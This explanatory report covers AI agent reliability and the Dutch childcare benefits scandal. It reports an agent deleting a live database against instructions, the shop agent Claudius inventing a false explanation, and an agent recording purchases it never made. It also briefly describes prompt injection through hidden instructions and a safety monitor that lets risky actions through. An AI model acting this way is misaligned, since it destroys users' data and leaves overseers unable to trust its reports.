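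The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, but the volume held the live database. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. Rental firms lost access to customer records and bookings. PocketOS recovered the data two days later.

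The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions without explicit permission. Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The agent's access token worked on both the live system and the test copy. Railway's software deleted the volume after a single command, without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. A token limited to the test copy would have prevented the deletion, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have limited the damage to a brief interruption.

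It's hard to tell how common such accidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. But Cyera sells protection against such damage, and a count of accidents means little without the number of jobs that agents completed safely. Losses also occur outside software companies. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

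### A shop run by a language model

Much office work depends on a long series of small judgements that each look harmless. Anthropic tested an AI agent on this kind of work in spring 2025 by letting its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered supplies and answered customers, who were Anthropic staff. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

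Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful items. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers. After an employee questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

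Claudius's strangest behaviour began on 31 March, when it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that software can't do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after falsely noting that security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the behaviour.

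For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent, Claudius, better tools, including a customer database and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer but more realistic. A person still had to approve every purchase.

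A second agent is a weak check if it is likely to make the same mistakes as the first. Anthropic also added an AI manager, named Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite this manager. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

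Customers could still cheat the shop. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test it in their newsroom, the reporters used forged company documents to get everything free (*We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, 2025). Cheating had become harder by June 2026, when an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a Fortune conference rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

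When the Fortune agent received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. As at Replit, anyone relying on the agent's own records would have thought the work was done.

By the time of the conference, Andon Labs had agents running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden, where they also hired the staff. The company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune that he doubts people could run the vending machine much better. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a vending machine, which is a far simpler business than a café.

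### How much work agents can do

Most paid work done on a computer is harder than selling snacks. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Each agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

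The best agent managed this on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that rate, a client who gave it every project would still get substandard work on more than half of them.

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how difficult a task an agent can handle. It times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

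The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster than people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that applies to the latest figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis, so the rapid improvement is much better established than the horizon's exact length.

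Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human testers to new hires or outside contractors, who don't know the project. An experienced employee knows which customers tend to complain and why an unusual piece of code was written. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

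Agents do even worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why half is not enough

An agent that succeeds half the time can often be useful if a person checks its results, but an office that leaves it unattended bears the consequences when it fails.

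More reliable performance is possible only on much shorter tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its original 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon at 80 percent success was about a fifth of the horizon at 50 percent. If that ratio still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent falls to a little over five hours at 80 percent. Extending the same curve to 99 percent gives about eight minutes, but this is only a rough extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks. The higher success rates are the ones that matter for unattended work. In payroll, for example, an office wouldn't accept errors in one payslip out of five.

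Long tasks are difficult partly because small risks of error compound. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

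This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the job, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes. If a check after each step catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the agent's effective reliability per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. METR's paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Running code exposes many errors immediately, whereas sending an email with the wrong tone produces no error message. This difference helps explain why agents are so good at programming.

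Retrying a failed task helps an agent less than it seems to, because attempts at the same task aren't independent. If they were, an agent with a 50 percent chance on each attempt and a dependable test of the final result would succeed at least once in seven attempts 99 percent of the time. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying could not have raised its success rate above about two-thirds. Retrying also doesn't help if the first attempt did damage that a retry can't undo, such as deleting a database.

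### Time saved and time spent checking

An agent saves its user time only if checking its work is quick enough. For example, an agent might succeed at half of the jobs that would each take a person an hour. If checking takes 15 minutes per job, the person spends that time on every job and another hour redoing each failed one, for an average of 45 minutes per job. If checking takes 30 minutes, the average is an hour and the agent saves no time. In general, the checking time divided by the time the person would need to do the job must be less than the agent's success rate. This calculation leaves out the time spent explaining the job to the agent.

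The productivity studies broadly fit this pattern. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support workers whose software suggested replies. With the suggestions, workers resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained the most. A worker can check a suggested reply in seconds and ignore it if it's wrong.

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or banned for each task. With AI they took 19 percent longer. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Yet they estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20 percent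 faster, so people's own impressions are poor evidence that an agent is saving them time.

Those tools are now badly out of date. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer ones, and in February 2026 it estimated that developers from the original study took 18 percent less time with AI, while newly recruited developers took 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. They probably understate the gain, because many developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Few offices have as many skilled AI users as Anthropic, or as much work that a computer can check.

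Effects across whole economies have been smaller. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots might affect. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, and the chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours. The data come from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common. They are therefore better evidence of how slowly offices change than of what agents can do.

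Some of the time one worker saves by using AI is also lost by colleagues who receive the work. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 US desk workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, 40 percent said they had received AI-generated work in the past month that looked finished but wasn't much use. They spent nearly two hours dealing with each case, though the sender may have counted the work as a productivity gain.

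### Safeguards and what they cost

Companies can reduce the damage from an agent's mistakes without making the model any more reliable.

| Safeguard | How it would have helped | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | PocketOS's agent couldn't have reached the live data | The agent stops whenever it needs access that nobody foresaw |
| Test copies | Replit's agent would have deleted a copy | Somebody has to keep the copy realistic |
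| Reversible actions | Both companies could have restored their data within minutes | Storage, and a delay before anything is really gone |
| Human approval | Someone might have refused either deletion | Staff time and attention |

Limited permissions probably give the most protection for the effort, because they work however badly the model behaves. But somebody has to decide in advance what access each job needs, and people in a hurry tend to grant access to everything. Test copies suit software much better than other office work, since dealings with customers can't be tried out on a copy first. They also have to be truly separate from the live system, which PocketOS's wasn't.

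Some actions are harder to undo than others. A company can keep deleted files for 30 days, but it can't recall a payment or an insulting email as easily. An agent can instead draft payments and emails for a person to send, which still saves much of the time if the drafts are good.

Human approval of an agent's actions can turn into a formality. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its requests for permission, according to the company's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). This figure doesn't show how many requests they read, because most are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and very experienced users do so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them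 watch for trouble instead of approving each step.

Users understandably tire of permission requests. An agent that asks for permission 200 times a day takes up 50 minutes if the user spends 15 seconds on each request. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the user will receive a dangerous one about once a week, after nearly a thousand safe ones. People who supervise reliable automation in cars and cockpits stop checking under much the same conditions.

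People are more likely to read an agent's permission requests if it asks less often and only about things that matter. Anthropic found that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network, cut permission requests by 84 percent in the company's own use. Anthropic has also tried using a second model to screen actions and block the risky ones. This model wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, but it let through 17 percent of a small set in which the agent had really gone too far. It is useful for someone who would otherwise approve everything, but it isn't reliable enough to protect a company's only copy of a database.

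A web page, email or document can also contain hidden instructions written for the agent reading it. The agent may follow them, because its language model receives the user's request and the outside material as one stream of text. Better training has made this less likely but hasn't eliminated it. The most dependable defence is again to limit access, so that an agent that reads messages from strangers can't also send out confidential files or move money.

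### Who pays for a mistake

When an agent causes damage, the business using it usually bears the loss first. PocketOS had to rebuild records by hand while its data were missing, and its customers had to manage without their bookings. PocketOS could blame Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and each of them could blame the others or PocketOS's own choices about access and backups. Software contracts commonly limit a supplier's liability to roughly the fees the customer has paid, which may be a tiny fraction of the loss.

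A business generally can't avoid responsibility for harm to a customer by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The chatbot only gave information, but the tribunal's reasoning seems at least as strong for an agent that a company has authorised to act. Andon Labs accepts this kind of responsibility for its shop in San Francisco, where it formally employs the two workers its agent hired and guarantees their pay.

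The EU's new product liability rules will help some victims, because they also cover destroyed data. But they compensate only individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes, so a company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts.

Insurance could fill the gap, but insurers have little claims history for agents, as with Aurora's trucks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. A small firm that connects an agent to its accounts may therefore bear the whole risk without knowing it.

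## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: routine decisions about people

PocketOS knew almost at once that its database was gone, but when a government office wrongly treats a parent as a fraudster, the parent may be the only person who knows about the mistake and may need years to prove it. This happened to thousands of families in the Netherlands. A self-learning model chose some of them for checks, and the case has become Europe's best-known warning about automated decisions, meaning decisions about people made wholly or mainly by software. But officials made the decisions that ruined people, under a very harsh reading of the law.

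The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, pays in advance and checks the details later. Families get money quickly, but a mistake can grow into a large debt before anyone notices. Advance payment also attracts fraud. One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home. Politicians demanded a tougher approach, and in April 2013 the office began using a risk model.

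### How the model chose whom to check

*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, describes how the model worked. Each month, before the office paid anyone, the model scored new applications and changes from 0 to 1 for the risk that they contained an error. Staff had trained it on thousands of applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. For example, if incorrect applications came more often from parents who lived over 10 km from their childcare, a long distance raised the score.

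The model used several dozen such indicators, including income, number of children, existing benefit debts and whether the applicant had a partner. One was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one raised the score. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

The average score was 0.05. The office told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, then those with the highest scores below that. How far down they went depended on how many staff were free, so a score that led to a check in one month might not in the next.

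The official who received the file saw neither the score nor the reason for it. This had an advantage, because an official who sees a score of 0.95 may expect to find something wrong. But it also kept the official from noticing when the model had selected someone for a poor reason. The official asked for documents and compared them with the legal conditions. New applicants waited for the money during this check, sometimes for months.

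The training data had problems too. According to a second letter, from December 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*), some of the first examples came from a list of suspected fraud cases. Later the office added officials' verdicts on applications the model itself had selected and on some chosen at random. The ministry admits that officials wrongly cut benefits when parents didn't send documents or the office failed to record them properly. If those cases went into the training data as incorrect applications, the model was partly learning to flag people who struggle with paperwork.

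### The model, the law and the officials

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) blames the model for false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents. Later figures suggest that the model played a smaller part. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, found that the model had selected just over 80,000 people, most of whom were claiming help with rent. About 5,500 of them were among the 43,753 people the state had recognised as victims of the childcare scandal by the end of 2025, so the model had selected about one in eight of the recognised victims.

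Officials noticed many of the others through fraud investigations into childcare providers, after which the office checked the parents who used those providers. The ministry first told parliament that these investigations didn't use the model. It corrected this in April 2022 in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), because a team that helped start the investigations had also received the risk scores.

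Once a check began, the law caused much of the harm. Suppose childcare costs a family €10,000 a year, of which the state pays €8,000 and the parents owe €2,000. If the parents had proof of only €1,900 in payments, the office could reclaim the whole €8,000 instead of the roughly €100 in dispute. Officials applied the rules this way until October 2019.

Officials made things worse by labelling some parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", often with little evidence and at times only because the debt was large. Parents with this label could be refused a repayment plan that fitted the family's income. Officials gave the label in about 12 percent of the childcare cases the model had selected. Yet of the 2,400 files in the benefits office's sample, half of which the model had selected, officials had passed only six to a fraud team.

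The same study compared the model's selections with other checks on high-risk applications. Excluding a group chosen because they were victims, 29 percent of the people sampled in each childcare group were later recognised as victims. Officials therefore seem to have treated people much the same however their files were selected. The model could still have contributed to the harm, because it helped decide who was checked, and any check put people at risk.

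### Debts and compensation

Parents had to repay thousands of euros, sometimes far more. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* describes the case of Leysner, a student with three children under six, who received a bill for over €100,000. Her ordeal lasted nine years.

In July 2020 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office had broken privacy law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, by using nationality in the model and by using it to search for organised fraud. It judged the last two discriminatory. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for these violations in 2021, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over its list of suspected fraudsters. The government resigned in January 2021, but an election was only two months away and Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister after it.

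Compensation has cost far more than the fines. The state had spent about €6.9 billion on compensation, debt relief, other support and administration by the end of 2025, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to parliament. That is nearly €160,000 for each recognised victim, although the average victim receives about €40,400 after a full assessment.

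The compensation office's quick first check turned down 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. But people involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more, as Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports. That would come to at least €600 million, which the state isn't asking parents to repay.

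The office had nearly finished its full assessments by the end of 2025, but many parents are still waiting for a decision on an objection or on further damages. Courts had set it 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083. The government wants to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. In September 2026 a foundation that settles many of the remaining claims was handling about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

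Some affected families had children taken into care, and the state has not yet carried out a promised review of all those cases, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). A court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim in a ruling published on 25 November 2026 (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). Other children may now bring similar claims.

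### Why a good score accuses honest people

The parliamentary inquiry of 2024 criticised the office for confusing the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. Errors are common, and officials reduced or stopped 60 to 70 percent of the benefits the model selected. Fraud is much rarer, so even an accurate fraud score is misleading, much as rare emergencies make false alarms a problem in automatic braking.

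Suppose an office receives 100,000 applications, of which 1 percent are fraudulent. Its model flags 90 percent of the fraudulent applications and 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Applications | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 |

Only 15 percent of the flagged applications are fraudulent, so an official who treats every flag as probable fraud will be wrong about 85 percent of the time.

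Suppose 4,000 of the applicants are non-citizens, who are as honest as everyone else. With the same 5 percent error rate, the model would wrongly flag 198 of them. If citizenship affects the score so that the model wrongly flags 30 percent of honest non-citizens, the number rises to 1,188. Non-citizens would then face 20 percent of the false accusations while making up 4 percent of applicants. A flag would also be weaker evidence of fraud for them, because only 3 percent of the flagged non-citizens would be fraudsters.

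*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), the Dutch government's own analysis, found that 21 percent of the childcare applicants selected by the risk classification model weren't Dutch citizens, compared with 4 percent of all recipients. A non-citizen was about six times as likely to be selected as a citizen. Some of the selected applications contained errors, so the figures don't show how many selections were unfair.

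Removing nationality from the childcare model apparently changed little. The office dropped it in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. In a month of 2019 that the government examined, non-citizens still made up 21 percent of the 1,000 highest scores. Other indicators can stand in for nationality, such as the time since the applicant's Dutch social security number was activated. The median was 2 years for the childcare applicants the model selected and 28 years for all recipients. Low incomes and single parenthood also raised the score, and either may be more common among recent immigrants.

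### Can officials catch the mistakes?

The office had good reasons to use software. It expects to pay out about €22 billion in 8.3 million benefits in 2026, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). If an official spent 15 minutes a year on each benefit, the work would take about 1,300 full-time staff. Software can check an application before the first payment, which is the best time to find an honest mistake. It can also apply the same test to everyone, whereas two officials may disagree about the same file. The office still thinks it needs some way to select cases and has been testing a new model for rent benefits.

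The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, but in the Netherlands a person always did, and the scandal still happened. Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that 85 percent of the accusations made by software alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a person had been involved. Human involvement probably reduced the errors but left many, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

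People did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child abuse hotline used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the score's recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, whereas Dutch officials had a list of legal conditions and were often missing a document.

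Reviewers can also share the software's biases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants trusted an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Civil servants tested shortly after the scandal didn't show this pattern, perhaps because it had made them more careful.

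Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. This demand seems reasonable and easy to meet. An office could slip some applications it knows to be correct into the flagged pile and count how many its officials reject.

### Article 22, SCHUFA and the AI Act

Public agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia also use algorithms to look for benefit fraud, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* European law limits such systems in two main ways.

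Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract with the person requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

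The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in a case where a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no remedy, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been required to explain it.

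It's unclear whether this ruling would have helped the Dutch parents. The officials who decided whether someone was entitled to a benefit never saw the score, so they couldn't draw on it. But the score largely determined whose payments would be stopped for a check, and a low-income family could argue that losing several months of payments is a significant effect.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 fits the Dutch case better, because it covers software that public bodies use to assess people's eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. It classes such systems as high-risk, and a system that profiles people remains high-risk even if it does only preparatory work. The table compares some of the Act's main duties with what happened in the Netherlands.

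| Duty under the AI Act | What the Dutch office did |
|---|---|
| Examine training data for bias | Used suspected fraud cases as early examples |
| Keep technical records | Didn't document the model's training before March 2016 |
| Let human overseers understand and override the output | Hid the score and the reasons from officials |
| Assess the effect on people's rights before use | Approved a privacy assessment in March 2021, after the model had been shut down |

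None of these duties applies yet. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU postponed them because companies were still waiting for technical standards and guidance, and the rules for benefit systems now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The regulation that made the change took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still stuck in negotiations that summer, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

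### Explanation and appeal

The AI Act will also give people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR already requires a company to explain in plain terms how it used a person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough.

Even a willing office might have struggled to do this with the Dutch model. Its indicators interacted, and the ministry says it can't work out how much each one contributed to a score. A simpler model would have been easier to explain, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. But a parent whose benefit had stopped mostly needed simpler information, such as which document was missing and how to send it.

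The benefits office studied 100 childcare applications that the model had selected and officials had stopped. Officials had written to 92 of the applicants for information and received no complete reply from 88. They sent a reminder to six. In some of its work, the office stopped the benefit on the same day it sent the reminder, although the law required it to wait until the deadline had passed.

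Thirty of those 100 applicants objected or asked for a review, and 21 succeeded. People with a strong case are more likely to object, so the other 70 decisions may have been sounder. Still, across all the applications the model selected, people filed only about 3,700 objections to some 60,000 cuts. An office that waits for complaints will miss many of its mistakes, especially when the people affected are poor, busy or unsure of their Dutch. It could instead recheck a random sample of its decisions every month.

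Parents who did appeal could still lose under the all-or-nothing rule. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld that reading of the law for years before abandoning it in October 2019.
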